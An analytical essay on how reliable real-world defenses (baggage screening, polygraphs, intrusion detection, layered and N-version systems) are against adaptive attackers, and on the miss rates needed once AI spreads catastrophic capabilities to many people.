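# How reliable real-world defenses are against adversaries who adapt

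## What it means for a defense to be reliable

The reliability of a defense against deliberate attack is the share of attacks it stops. Airports screen bags for bombs, banks screen payments for fraud, email providers filter out spam, and inspectors keep accounts of enriched uranium. People study all of these defenses to find ways past them. Engineers, statisticians, psychologists and criminologists have each measured how well such defenses work, but they have rarely counted the same thing.

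Interest in how reliable defenses are has grown with concern about diffusion, the spread of a capability from a few actors to many. The question is whether defenses, judging by how they perform now, could stop nearly everyone who would misuse a dangerous capability once it spreads. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, a January 2026 essay, Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, argues that mass destruction takes both motive and ability, and that few people now have both, since somebody able to release a plague is probably a trained biologist with a career to lose. He fears that AI systems will guide untrained people through the work, giving the ability to those who have the motive. However rare the motive, he writes, "it only has to materialize once." He takes seriously the objection that most disturbed individuals may lack the patience for months of work or may dislike a weapon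 that could infect them, but he thinks these are flimsy protection.

Capabilities can spread quickly. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026), Barry found that the best downloadable AI model scored as well on hacking skills as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. More attackers make more attempts, and Lohn points out in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) that defenders must then stop a larger share of those attempts to keep the number of intrusions the same.

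### The basic rates

An attempt is one try by one attacker to get past a defense. The stop rate is the share of attempts that the defense stops, and the miss rate is the share that it fails to stop. The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless items or people that the defense wrongly flags. *A Survey on Security Metrics* (2016) writes the miss rate as Pr(not A | I) and the false-alarm rate as Pr(A | not I), where I is an intrusion and A is an alarm. This notation counts an alarm as a stop, which is right only if somebody acts on the alarm.

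Coverage is the share of items or people that a defense examines. If attackers cannot tell which items will be examined, the overall stop rate is coverage multiplied by the stop rate among the items examined. A port that scans one container in twenty, with a scanner that catches 90% of the bombs put through it, would then stop 4.5% of bombs. If attackers can tell which containers will be scanned, they use the others, and the stop rate may be close to zero.

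### Why fewer misses cost more false alarms

Most detectors, human or mechanical, weigh evidence. A baggage screener, for example, judges how suspicious each bag looks and sends those above some threshold for a search. Some harmless bags look more suspicious than some dangerous ones, so no threshold separates them perfectly. Lowering the threshold catches more bombs but also sends more harmless bags for a search.

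In *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage* (Sterchi, Hättenschwiler and Schwaninger, 2019), 31 professional airport screeners each judged 128 X-ray images, half of which contained a prohibited item such as a gun, knife or bomb. For half of the images, the screeners worked as they would at a checkpoint. For the rest, they were told to pass a bag only if they could recognize every object in it as harmless. The comparison excludes ten screeners who hardly changed their behavior. Under the stricter instruction, the other 21 stopped 90% of bags containing prohibited items familiar from training, up from 79%, but they also stopped 25% of harmless bags, up from 9%. Eye tracking showed no significant change in how often they looked at the prohibited item, which suggests that the instruction changed their judgment but had little effect on how they searched.

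The trade-off between stopping dangerous bags and stopping harmless ones gets worse as the stop rate approaches 100%. Researchers often summarize a screener's ability as d′ = z(stop rate) − z(false-alarm rate), where z converts a proportion into standard deviations on the normal curve. The formula assumes that suspicion varies as much among dangerous bags as among harmless ones. Sterchi and colleagues found a better fit when they assumed it varies more among dangerous bags, possibly because some weapons are much harder to recognize than others. At a stop rate of 99%, far beyond anything in the experiment, extending the d′ curve gives a false-alarm rate above 50%, and extending the better-fitting curve gives one above 80%. Screeners would then be searching most of the luggage, though these figures are extrapolations and only their direction can be trusted.

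Only a more accurate test can reduce missed threats and false alarms at the same time. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) illustrates this with lie detectors, which record heart rate and other bodily responses while an examiner asks questions. It considers 10,000 government employees, 10 of them spies, and assumes the test is more accurate than the research supports. A threshold low enough to catch 8 of the spies also flags 1,598 loyal employees. Raising the threshold cuts the false alarms to 39 but lets 8 of the 10 spies pass.

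Those figures are so lopsided because of the base rate, the share of the population that is actually guilty. The National Research Council found that the base rate affects the number of false alarms per correct detection far more than either the test's threshold or its accuracy. If the same hypothetical test were given to 10,000 criminal suspects, half of them guilty, at least 83% of those who failed would be guilty, whereas at least 95% of those who failed among the 10,000 employees would be innocent.

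False alarms are an even greater problem when screening luggage for bombs. If one bag in a million is dangerous and the false-alarm rate is 1%, screening a million bags raises about 10,000 alarms, at most one of them real. Even with a perfect stop rate, staff would still have to sort through all the false alarms. To get down to about one false alarm for each real threat, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to one in a million. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) used the same reasoning to conclude that false alarms, more than misses, limit software that watches computer networks for intruders. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux*, a 2022 review of cybersecurity research, found that false-alarm rates had improved only nominally since then. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025) explains that collecting more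 data on each person can increase false alarms, because the more attributes a system compares, the more innocent people match several of them by chance.

Many false alarms are tolerable if a second check is accurate and easy to do. Doctors can follow a rough screening test with a more accurate one, and airport staff can open a bag that sets off an alarm. The National Research Council knew of no such follow-up for the polygraph, and advised against relying on polygraphs to screen employees.

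### What a percentage is a percentage of

With its threshold set to spare loyal employees, the hypothetical polygraph classifies more than 99.5% of the 10,000 people correctly but misses 8 of the 10 spies. An examiner who passed everyone without testing them would be right about 99.9% of them. Overall accuracy is nearly useless for judging the polygraph because almost everyone tested is loyal.

Published figures on defenses use several denominators: attempts, items inspected, money, or years without a disaster. An invented example shows how much the choice can change the result. A depot handles a million parcels a year, and smugglers have put contraband in 2,000 of them. Staff open 100,000 parcels, including 1,010 of the smugglers', and find the contraband in 1,000. The other 1,000 contraband parcels reach their buyers. The seized goods were worth $1 million and the missed goods $4 million.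 Staff therefore stopped 50% of the smuggling attempts, caught 99% of the contraband parcels they opened, and seized 20% of the contraband by value. None of the parcels held a bomb, so the depot also had a year without a disaster.

| What the depot reports | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Parcels that were harmless or stopped | 999,000 of 1,000,000 | 99.9% |
| Contraband found in the parcels opened | 1,000 of 1,010 | 99% |
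| Attempts stopped (the stop rate) | 1,000 of 2,000 | 50% |
| Contraband stopped, by value | $1 million of $5 million | 20% |
| Years without a disaster | 1 of 1 | 100% |

The 50% figure matters to a smuggler deciding whether to post a parcel, and to anyone asking what would happen if the parcels held something far more dangerous. The figure by value matters to a bank or a tax office, which can absorb many small losses. A year without disaster is the weakest evidence in the table, because it may be that nobody tried to cause one.

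### How an adversary differs from an accident

Engineers have a good method for estimating how often a pump or a valve will fail, called probabilistic risk assessment. They count past failures and work out how failures combine to get a probability. This works because a pump's failure is not timed to coincide with its backup being out for repair. An adaptive adversary, meaning an attacker who studies a defense and changes method in response, may deliberately attack while the backup is out.

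The X-ray experiment indicates how large the effect can be. Working as they normally would, the screeners found 79% of the prohibited items they knew from training but only 58% of items new to them. If weapons turned up at random, half of them familiar and half new, the screeners would miss about 32%. If an attacker knows to bring an unfamiliar knife, the miss rate is 42%. The average failure rate over all conditions is the relevant measure for a random hazard, but an attacker who can choose the conditions moves the relevant rate toward the worst case, which defenders may not know.

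Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, describe several ways the engineering method goes wrong. In one, experts rank five possible attacks by likelihood, and the attacker learns the ranking. If the attacker avoids the top two because the defender is probably ready for them, and the bottom two because they are unlikely to work, the third becomes the most likely attack and the ranking is wrong. In another, the odds of success vary from day to day, and the attacker strikes only when they exceed some level. A patient attacker sets the level high, waits longer and succeeds more often, so the defense's miss rate depends on how patient the attacker is.

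In their longest example, an attacker can choose between two plans, A and B. Both sides believe that A would succeed with probability 0.3 and B with probability 0.6, and that a success against an unprotected target would kill a million people. The defender can guard heavily against one plan, which cuts its death toll to 100,000, or lightly against both, which cuts either toll to 200,000. Under conventional analysis, the defender expects the attacker to choose B and so guards against B alone. But if the attacker can find out in advance whether B would work, they will use B if it would (probability 0.6) and switch to A if it wouldn't (probability 0.4). Guarding against B alone then saves 0.6 × 900,000 = 540,000 lives on average, while guarding lightly against both saves 0.6 × 800,000 + 0.4 × 0.3 × 800,000 = 576,000. The margin is small and the numbers are made up, but the example shows that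 the right choice depends on what the attacker can learn, which the defender may not know.

In one variant, the attacker can test both plans beforehand and gives up if neither would work. The chance of an attack falls from certainty to 72%, which Brown and Cox count as a reduced threat. But by their numbers, every attack that still goes ahead succeeds, so the chance of a successful attack rises from 60% to 72%.

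So a defense's past record is a poorer guide to its future than a pump's record is. The National Academies noted this difficulty for nuclear plants, where the likelihood of an attack depends on the motives, expertise and technical means of people the analysts may know little about. Predictions based on the record can be too optimistic or too pessimistic. Lohn notes that attackers in computer networks choose the target and the moment and often need only one success, but that they must usually get past several defenses in turn and may expose their methods with each failed try. Defenders share what they learn from those failures. Counts of attempts also leave out some would-be attackers, who look at a defense and never try.

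### Why no evidence measures the miss rate directly

Computing a miss rate requires the number of attempts, including the successful ones that nobody noticed (the dark figure). That number is almost never available for real attacks, and each kind of evidence involves a different way of working without it.

In theoretical work, researchers assume a miss rate and derive what follows from it. Undercover tests can measure the rate, because the testers know how many forbidden items they carried, but testers are not criminals and may try only the methods they thought of. Laboratory tests also have a known number of attempts, but they lack realism. Volunteers in polygraph studies lie about mock crimes with little at stake, and the National Research Council judged that such studies tend to overstate accuracy. It expected field studies to overstate accuracy too, where researchers often have no independent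 way to establish who was lying.

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications on people searching images for a target. When targets were rare, searchers demanded much more evidence before reporting one, though their ability to tell targets from clutter hardly changed. In some experiments this raised the miss rate from 10% to 30% or 40%. A test with a weapon in every second bag, like the one Sterchi and colleagues ran, may therefore overstate the share of weapons that screeners catch at a real checkpoint. The size of the effect there is uncertain, because it was larger when searchers learned after each image whether they had been right, which airport screeners seldom do, and because smaller studies tended to report bigger effects. Many airports insert fictional threat images into the X-rays of real bags,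 which gives screeners practice and feedback. Managers also get a score, but it measures only how well screeners detect stored images of known weapons.

Other evidence comes from ordinary operations. Loss records, such as a bank's fraud figures, cover the successful attacks that somebody reported and usually measure them in money. Inspection counts show what share of items inspectors opened and how many finds they made, but not what was in the items they didn't open. Analysts calculate the seizure rate for illegal drugs by dividing the amount seized by an estimate of the total supply, so any error in that estimate makes the rate wrong too. Nuclear inspectors compare the material that should be in a plant with the material they can measure there. A gap may be a theft or a measurement error, and a theft smaller than the measurement error may leave no visible gap.

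## How reliable defenses must be if many people can cause a catastrophe

How low a defense's miss rate must be depends on how many people attack and how much damage one success does. If many people attack and any one success would be a catastrophe, the miss rate must be close to zero. A philosopher and a physician worked out versions of this argument before it became common in discussions of AI. Both feared that a very destructive technology might turn out to be easy to use.

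### Easy nukes

Making an atomic bomb takes several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to produce. Bostrom (2019), in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, asks what would have happened if anyone could have set off a nuclear explosion with a battery, a metal object and some glass. He doubts that a government could have contained the method, even if it had learned of it early. Scientists abroad would have rediscovered it despite a domestic ban on nuclear physics, and people would have hidden some glass and batteries from confiscation. Nihilists, extortionists and people who just wanted to see what would happen would then have destroyed many cities.

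Bostrom uses the term "apocalyptic residual" for the people who would destroy civilization even at high cost to themselves. He calls a technology a Type-1 vulnerability if it is so destructive and so easy to use that these people would very probably devastate civilization. By devastation he means something at least as bad as 15% of the world's population dying, or global output falling by more than half for over a decade. He finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to a residual that no punishment would deter.

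That figure is a judgment, which Bostrom supports by pointing to the variety of human motives. Among billions of people, some will choose almost any action, however self-defeating, out of hatred, revenge, delusion or curiosity. He also notes that Aum Shinrikyo and Al-Qaeda sought nuclear and biological weapons. Those cases show that the motive exists but are little evidence of how common it is. People who know they lack the means seldom try, so past attempts may understate how many people would try if the means were easy to get.

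Most remedies fail in this scenario because the knowledge doesn't stay secret, the materials are widely available, and the threat of prison doesn't deter people who accept being caught. Bostrom concludes that states would need to prevent individuals and small groups, "with extremely high reliability", from carrying out highly illegal acts. He illustrates this with a world in which everyone wears a camera and microphone around the neck, software monitors the feeds, and officers step in when it flags something. He calculates that this would cost $140 per person per year, less than 1% of world output. He leaves open whether a technology that would let so many people cause a catastrophe is waiting to be discovered. He deliberately says almost nothing about the dangers of the surveillance, which he considers well known.

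In the easy-nukes story, a defense could prevent the devastation of civilization without being near-perfect, because no single bomb would cause it. Suppose each bomb killed a million people. Killing 15% of 8 billion people would take 1,200 bombs, so a defense facing 8,000 attempts in a year could stay below Bostrom's threshold by stopping slightly more than 85% of them. Nobody would call that defense adequate, but the reliability needed to stay below the threshold depends heavily on the damage from one success. Bostrom similarly compares two projects that would each take five semi-skilled people a year. If the result is one small nuclear bomb, most cities would probably survive. If it is a germ that can kill billions after release at a single point, he expects civilization to last only a few years.

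### Sotos's model of survival

Sotos (2018), in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, gives a formula for how long a civilization survives when any one of many actors can end it. He developed it to explain why astronomers have found no signs of other civilizations, but he also applies it to Earth. E is the number of actors (individuals, groups or states) who control a means of ending civilization, and P is the probability that a given actor triggers it in a given year. Civilization survives a year if no actor does, which has probability (1 − P)^E, and it survives y years with probability (1 − P)^(Ey). Setting this to one half gives a median survival time of about 0.7/(EP) years, so doubling the number of capable actors halves the median.

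Sotos assumes that the actors decide independently, that E and P stay constant, that the weapon always works and that civilization ends the first time somebody uses it. P covers accidents and folly as well as malice. He includes no separate term for defense and treats a better defense as a reduction in E.

Sotos puts E today at about 2, counting the leaders of the United States and Russia. To estimate how much biotechnology could raise it, he searched PubMed, an index of biomedical literature, for papers on genetic techniques from 2008 to 2015. The papers carried about 1.56 million different author names, of which about 180,000 appeared on five or more papers. These counts are a rough guide to how many people could exploit some future dangerous technique. Some authors publish under more than one name, and Sotos says that far fewer people engineer organisms today. If AI systems could guide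 untrained people through the work, as Amodei fears, the number of published authors would no longer indicate how many people could do it.

Sotos has no data on P, the yearly probability that any one actor ends civilization, so he tries several values. If there are 10,000 actors and P is one in ten million, civilization's median survival is about 700 years, but the chance that it has ended reaches 1% after 10 years. With the 179,765 more active authors and the same P, the median falls to 39 years. He also imagines a million hospital workers who routinely engineer viruses to treat cancer patients. To keep the risk below 1% for ten years, P would then have to be below one in a billion, which he calls "perhaps an impossibility, given human nature."

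Estimated survival time depends heavily on the assumption that the first use ends everything. Sotos describes an earlier model by Cooper, in which each of 10 billion people has a one-in-ten-million chance per year of releasing a germ that kills about half the population. Cooper found that humanity would last 8,000 years on average. With the same population and probability, Sotos's formula gives a median survival of about six hours. Humanity lasts longer in Cooper's model because it survives until fewer than 4,000 people are left, and each attack also halves the number of potential attackers.

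### The required miss rate

Reversing Sotos's reasoning shows how reliable a defense must be. Let N be the number of attempts in a year and m the miss rate, the chance that an attempt gets past all the defenses. If m is the same for every attempt and the outcomes are independent, all N attempts fail with probability (1 − m)^N, so the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − m)^N. To keep that chance at or below a limit r, the miss rate can be at most 1 − (1 − r)^(1/N), which is roughly r/N when r is small.

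If one in a million of the world's 8 billion people tried to cause a catastrophe once a year, there would be 8,000 attempts a year. To keep the yearly chance of any success to 1%, defenses could miss at most about 1.3 attempts in a million. Even accepting a 50% chance every year would require a miss rate below 87 in a million.

| Attempts per year | Highest miss rate for a 1% yearly chance of any success | Highest miss rate for a 10% yearly chance |
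|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 |
| 10 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 95 |
| 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 950 |
| 8,000 | 1 in 800,000 | 1 in 76,000 |

A 1% yearly chance is not especially safe either, since it adds up to a 63% chance over a century.

The tolerable miss rate depends on the number of attempts, which nobody knows. The 8,000 people may not all attack every year. If each tried once in fifty years of adult life, there would be 160 attempts a year and the tolerable miss rate would rise to 1 in 16,000. Restricting the ability to experts would raise it far more. If only Sotos's 179,765 authors could carry out an attack, and one in a million of them tried each year, there would be one attempt every five or six years. A defense that missed 1 attempt in 18 would then meet the 1% target. If the ability spread from those authors to everyone, the tolerable miss rate would become about 44,000 times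 smaller, even if nobody became more malicious.

When there are many attempts, moderately improving a defense may barely reduce the chance that at least one succeeds. A defense that misses 1% of 8,000 attempts a year lets through 80 on average. Halving its miss rate reduces that to 40, but at least one success is still practically certain. Halving the miss rate roughly halves the chance of any success only when successes are already rare.

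Bostrom reaches a similar conclusion about motives. He estimates that halving the apocalyptic residual, the people who would use such a weapon for mass destruction, would reduce the risk from Type-1 technologies by only 5% or 10%. A new weapon might let an average person kill anywhere from a million people to everyone, and he treats each factor of ten in that range as about equally likely. Halving the number of attackers saves civilization only if the number it could survive lies between the old number and the new one. The range from a million to 8 billion covers almost four factors of ten, and a factor of two is about 0.3 of one of them, so the chance of that is a little under 8%. Halving the share of attacks that defenses miss would also halve the number of successful attacks, so it would have the same small benefit.

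### When attempts are not independent

Attempts influence each other. Bostrom expects that one nuclear attack would give other people the idea, which would raise N just after a defense had failed. Attackers can also copy a method that worked.

Such links can make a first success less likely but repeated successes more likely. If a defense faces 100 attempts a year and misses 1% of them on average, the chance of at least one success in a year is 63% when the outcomes are independent. If the defense instead works perfectly in 99 years out of 100 and fails completely in the other, the average miss rate is still 1%, but the chance of any success in a given year falls to 1%. In the bad year, all 100 attempts succeed.

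The second defense is much better if one successful attack ends civilization, while the first is better if civilization can survive a few successful attacks but not a hundred. The formula therefore sets the required miss rate too low for some defenses that fail all at once, at least while attackers strike at random. Adaptive adversaries would save their attempts for the bad year, which would raise the average miss rate.

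### Restricting access or preparing for attacks

Toner (2025), in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, describes the AI version of the argument but disputes its conclusion. The premises are close to Amodei's, but they cover attacks on critical infrastructure as well as biological weapons. The argument is that some people will attempt such attacks, society cannot currently stop them reliably, and even one could kill thousands or millions, so the only way to manage the risk is to keep AI systems that could help with such attacks out of most people's hands.

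Toner considers *Superintelligence Strategy*, published by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang in March 2025, an unusually clear statement of this view. By her account, they want governments to track advanced computer chips, companies to secure the weights of dangerous models (the numbers that make up a trained AI system), and developers to build in technical safeguards against misuse. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, a May 2025 report from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, calls sufficient defense in every domain "a very strong requirement". A society with safe computer networks could still be helpless against an engineered disease. Restricting access limits how many people can cause a catastrophe, so ordinary defenses might be good enough.

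Toner agrees with every step except the last. She thinks restrictions cannot hold for long, because the cost of reaching any fixed level of AI capability falls quickly. An AI system that can help a novice make smallpox may at first need one of the world's largest computing clusters, but often only a couple of years later a similar system will run on a gaming chip in a laptop. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a collection of the research group's findings, includes an August 2025 estimate that this takes a year or less. Toner compares the situation to a world in which a nuclear bomb needs less and less uranium each year. Controls would become more invasive but less effective. Inspectors could begin by watching enrichment plants, but eventually they would have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, since soil contains traces of uranium.

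She proposes treating the period before a capability spreads as an "adaptation buffer", when defenders know roughly what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare. For computer security, she suggests helping operators of critical infrastructure rework their defenses, building the best models' abilities into widely used defensive software, and planning for recovery. For biology, she suggests screening orders for synthetic DNA, stockpiling protective equipment, monitoring for outbreaks, and developing drugs and vaccines that work against many germs. She stresses that she is no expert in either field and that these are sketches. She also supports delaying the open release of new capabilities to lengthen the buffer.

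Some of these measures lower the miss rate. DNA screening, for example, could stop an attacker before there is anything to release. Others limit the damage from a successful attack, so Toner's plan mainly challenges the premise that one success must remain intolerable. She does not promise that the plan will work, and writes "I don't particularly like our chances" about the case where AI advances so fast that several new threats arrive at once.

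*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi et al., 2024) challenges the same premise and proposes reducing the harm a capability causes at a given level of spread. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call resilience the most neglected defense against AI risks and say that it "must become central." They expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they want protection that does not depend on restricting access or making the models well behaved. Some officials seem to have reached the same view about hacking. In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, Uren (2026) discusses a June 2026 warning from the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries. He reads it as an admission that nobody can now confine AI's offensive abilities to well-meaning users, and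 he agrees.

These replies concern c, the share of successful attacks that grow into a catastrophe, and they are compatible with attempts being numerous and independent. The expected number of catastrophes in a year is N × m × c, where N is the number of attempts a year and m is the miss rate. If resilience contained 99 of every 100 successful attacks, the tolerable miss rate would be a hundred times higher. With 8,000 attempts a year, it would rise from 1 in 800,000 to about 1 in 8,000, and with 100 attempts, from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100. Cutting the number of attempts to a hundredth would have the same effect. The two camps disagree about which factor society can reduce further, and for how long.

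Resilience has its own difficulties. Attackers can pick the kind of attack that is hardest to contain, so an average value of c is of limited use. Sotos points out that if a million different biological attacks were possible and each took a year to counter, civilization could stay exposed for a million years. Unless people are already vaccinated, defenders must detect the outbreak, identify the germ, then develop, test, manufacture and distribute a treatment, perhaps in billions of doses, before the disease takes hold. Governments must also decide to act in time. Kapoor and colleagues themselves argue that people and organizations change more slowly than AI capabilities do. That may delay many of AI's effects, but it also slows the hospitals and power companies that need to prepare for lone attackers, who have no organization to reform.

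Restricting access and building resilience are compatible for a while, and Toner suspects that many supporters of restriction want little more than a delay of a year or two. People disagree most about restrictions meant to last indefinitely.

### How long the preparation time is

The usual way to estimate the buffer is to compare open-weight models, which anyone can download, with the best closed models, which users can access only through the developer. Once a model's weights are public, its developer can no longer withdraw it or monitor its use.

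Leading open-weight models are about half a year behind the frontier in hacking. In July 2026, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) put the gap at four to seven months, down from the six to ten months AISI had measured through most of 2025. Three months later, Barry estimated six to seven months. AISI's four-month figure comes from 70 tasks that each test a specific skill. Its seven-month figure comes from simulated attacks on whole networks, including a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Those networks had no active defenders, so the results show what a model can do against weak opposition.

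The newest measurement, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), compares a Chinese model whose weights became public in November with a closed model from June. The two performed about equally on three new simulated networks with stronger security, which puts the public model about five months behind. AISI concludes that this gap has broadly held since July, though everyone now has access to more capable models.

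Open models are closer to closed ones in general ability. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated that the best open model on December 3, 2026 matched a level that a public closed model had reached 93 days earlier. There is less evidence for biology, where a single success might do the most harm. The nonprofit SaferAI found that an earlier Chinese open model was a few months behind on both biology and hacking tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

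The real buffer may be longer than these figures. Raschka notes that companies may reach a given level of capability before they release anything, which gives defenders more time if the companies warn them. Toner would start counting even earlier, from the first clear forecast of a capability. In 2025 she thought the buffer had already begun for models that can help novices make known germs.

Defenders have already had one such buffer. In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could build sophisticated attacks on software by itself, and gave access only to selected defenders. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer et al., 2026) reports that these defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. An open model with comparable abilities, GLM-5.3, was available about five months after the announcement.

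Finding a vulnerability protects nobody until users install the fix, and publishing the fix can show attackers where to look. In a test that Epoch AI reported in October 2026, GLM-5.3 built working attacks on six Firefox releases, for roughly $1,000 each, from security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users. Software companies can send out many fixes within five months, but the capacity to produce vaccines quickly takes longer to build. Work on it would have to begin on the basis of a forecast, well before any dangerous model exists.

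## Whether several weak defenses add up to a strong one

Keeping the yearly chance of any successful attack below 1% against 8,000 attempts requires a miss rate of no more than about 1.3 in a million. No single defense has to be that reliable if an attacker must get past several in turn, called layers. If two layers each miss 10% of attempts, and getting past one makes it no easier to get past the other, together they miss only 1%. Six such layers would miss one in a million, which meets the target. This calculation assumes that the layers fail independently, but in most experiments that tested this, they didn't.

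### Independent layers

In *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales*, Lohn (2025) supposes that an attacker must get past n layers, each of which fails with probability p. An attempt gets past all of them with probability p^n, so the chance that at least one of N independent attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p^n)^N. Ten layers that each fail 43% of the time would together miss about 2 attempts in 10,000, and an attacker who made five attempts would have a 0.1% chance of succeeding at least once.

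Giving every layer the same p is cautious, because for a given average, equally strong layers make the weakest combination. For example, a layer that always fails and a layer that never fails average 50%, but together they stop every attack.

When the chance of any success is small, it is roughly N × p^n, where N is the number of attempts, n is the number of layers, and p is the chance that an attempt gets past each layer. Each extra layer multiplies the number of attempts the defense can withstand by 1/p, or about 2.3 if p is 43%. Seventeen more layers would keep the chance of any success at the same 0.1% against five million attempts. Lohn concludes that small increases in the number or quality of defenses can make up for exponential increases in attacks.

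How small the increase is depends on how effective each layer is. The table shows how many independent layers it takes to keep the chance that any attack succeeds in a given year to 1%.

| Miss rate of each layer | Layers needed for 8,000 attempts a year | Layers needed for 800,000 attempts a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6 | 8 |
| 30% | 12 | 16 |
| 50% | 20 | 27 |
| 90% | 129 | 173 |
| 96% | 333 | 446 |

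Twelve layers that each miss 30% would be enough for 8,000 attempts, and sixteen would be enough for 800,000. Nobody could run 333 checks on every parcel or passenger. Even twelve would cause false alarms. If each layer wrongly flags 1% of harmless items, and any one flag stops an item, twelve layers will stop up to 11% of harmless items.

N is the number of independent attempts, which may be far smaller than the number of attacks. If a worm tries one trick against a target and fails, it will usually fail every time it repeats that trick on the same target, even if it tries a million times. Lohn worries that AI could make each attempt different.

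### Attackers who learn from failure

In another version of the model, attackers learn. An attacker keeps trying a layer until it breaks, and it then stays broken for that attacker. If each try works with probability p, the attacker fails (1 − p)/p times on average before breaking the layer, or 19 times if p is 5%. Every attacker would get through eventually, so the layers help only because each try gives the defender a chance to notice. Once defenders notice an attacker, they repair everything that attacker broke. If a try goes unnoticed with probability u, Lohn puts the chance of breaking all n layers unnoticed at u^(n(1 − p)/p).

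In one example, 100,000 attackers each face 15 layers of defense. Each try has a 5% chance of breaking a layer and a 5% chance of being noticed. An attacker fails 285 times on average before breaking every layer, and the chance that all 285 failures go unnoticed is about 4.5 in ten million. That gives a 4.4% chance that at least one of the 100,000 attackers succeeds.

That figure is much too low, because the formula treats every attacker as having the average number of failures. Attackers who get lucky and break a layer within a few tries are the most likely to escape notice. The correct chance of breaking one layer before being noticed is p/(1 − u(1 − p)), which is about 51% here, so the chance of getting through all 15 is about 4.5 in 100,000. On average, four or five attackers would succeed, and the chance that at least one does is 99%. If defenders can also notice the try that breaks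 a layer, that chance falls to 87%.

Lohn's broader conclusion still holds after the correction, because attackers who learn face the equivalent of independent layers that each miss 51% of attacks. Seven more layers would bring the chance of any success back below 5%. Keeping the original 15 layers but doubling the detection rate to 10% would lower that chance to 1.2%. Lohn's formula gives about one in a hundred million for the same case.

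The model does not account for attackers telling each other which layers they have broken, which would weaken the defense, or for repairs made after catching one attacker, which would hinder the rest.

### How a shared weakness changes the result

An earlier paper, *Defense in Depth* (Lohn, 2019), allows for layers that tend to fail together. It multiplies the miss rate p by a dependence factor f for every layer after the first, so n layers have a combined miss rate of f^(n−1) × p^n. Suppose an attacker has a 30% chance of getting past the first layer but a 60% chance at each later one, because whatever worked once is likely to work again, so f is 2. Twelve layers would then miss about 1 attempt in 900, instead of the 1 in 1.9 million expected if they failed independently, and 8,000 attempts a year would produce eight or nine successes. Meeting the 1% target would take 26 layers.

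Layers can fail together even if they share no parts and were designed separately, because some attacks are harder to stop than others. Suppose that half of all attacks have a 10% chance of getting past any given layer and the other half have a 50% chance, so each layer misses 30% on average. Even if the layers fail independently for any one attack, about 1 attempt in 8,000 gets past all twelve layers of a twelve-layer defense. That is over 200 times the rate predicted by multiplying the 30% average across the layers. Nearly all the successes come from the harder kind of attack, and an attacker who uses only that kind gets through about once in 4,000 attempts.

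### Programs written separately

The best-known test of independence comes from software. Some safety-critical systems run several programs, written separately to the same specification, and act on the majority's answer. This method, called N-version programming, works best if different programmers make different mistakes. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) describes a test with 27 students at two universities. Each student wrote a program to decide from radar readings whether to launch an interceptor missile, and was told not to discuss the work with the others. Each program had to pass 200 test cases before it was run on a million more, generated at random.

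Six of the 27 programs never failed, and the average failure rate was about 0.07%. But two or more programs failed together in 1,255 cases. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) calculates that independent failures would have produced about 127 such cases. In two cases, eight programs failed together.

About half of the faults that Knight and Leveson found involved two or more programs, and students from both universities made each of the common faults they first examined. Several students overlooked one of the two ways three points can lie on a straight line. Four compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because of rounding. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem are harder for everyone. They also raise the possibility that testing removes unusual mistakes more readily than common ones.

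Knight and Leveson warned that their result came from one small program and did not prove the method useless. Some of the method's supporters attacked the experiment anyway, and Knight and Leveson called these critics' statements inaccurate in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

Forty years later, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus gave the same specification to AI coding agents, using 23 models and three programming languages (*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, 2026). Of 69 attempts, 48 produced a program that passed the 200 initial cases. In the million further cases, two or more programs failed on the same case 429 times, compared with the 115 expected if their failures were independent. Many agents made the same mistake about the smallest circle that can enclose three points, and changing the model or the language did not reliably prevent it.

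Majority voting still helped. The average program failed on 387 cases, while the average group of three failed on 131. If the programs had failed independently at the same individual rates, groups of three would have failed on about 0.3 cases on average. The worst program failed on more than 10,000 cases, but the other two members of a group could outvote it, and the worst groups failed on 419. Voting could not help when two of the three members were wrong on the same case.

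### Antivirus engines that miss the same files

Unlike software tested on random cases, antivirus engines (the parts of antivirus products that decide whether a file is malicious) face people trying to get past them. *Diversity for Security* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) studied 1,599 malicious files that decoy computers had collected in 2008. The researchers submitted each file daily, for up to 30 days, to VirusTotal, a service that runs files through many companies' engines. They excluded the six worst of 32 engines to avoid exaggerating the benefit of combining engines.

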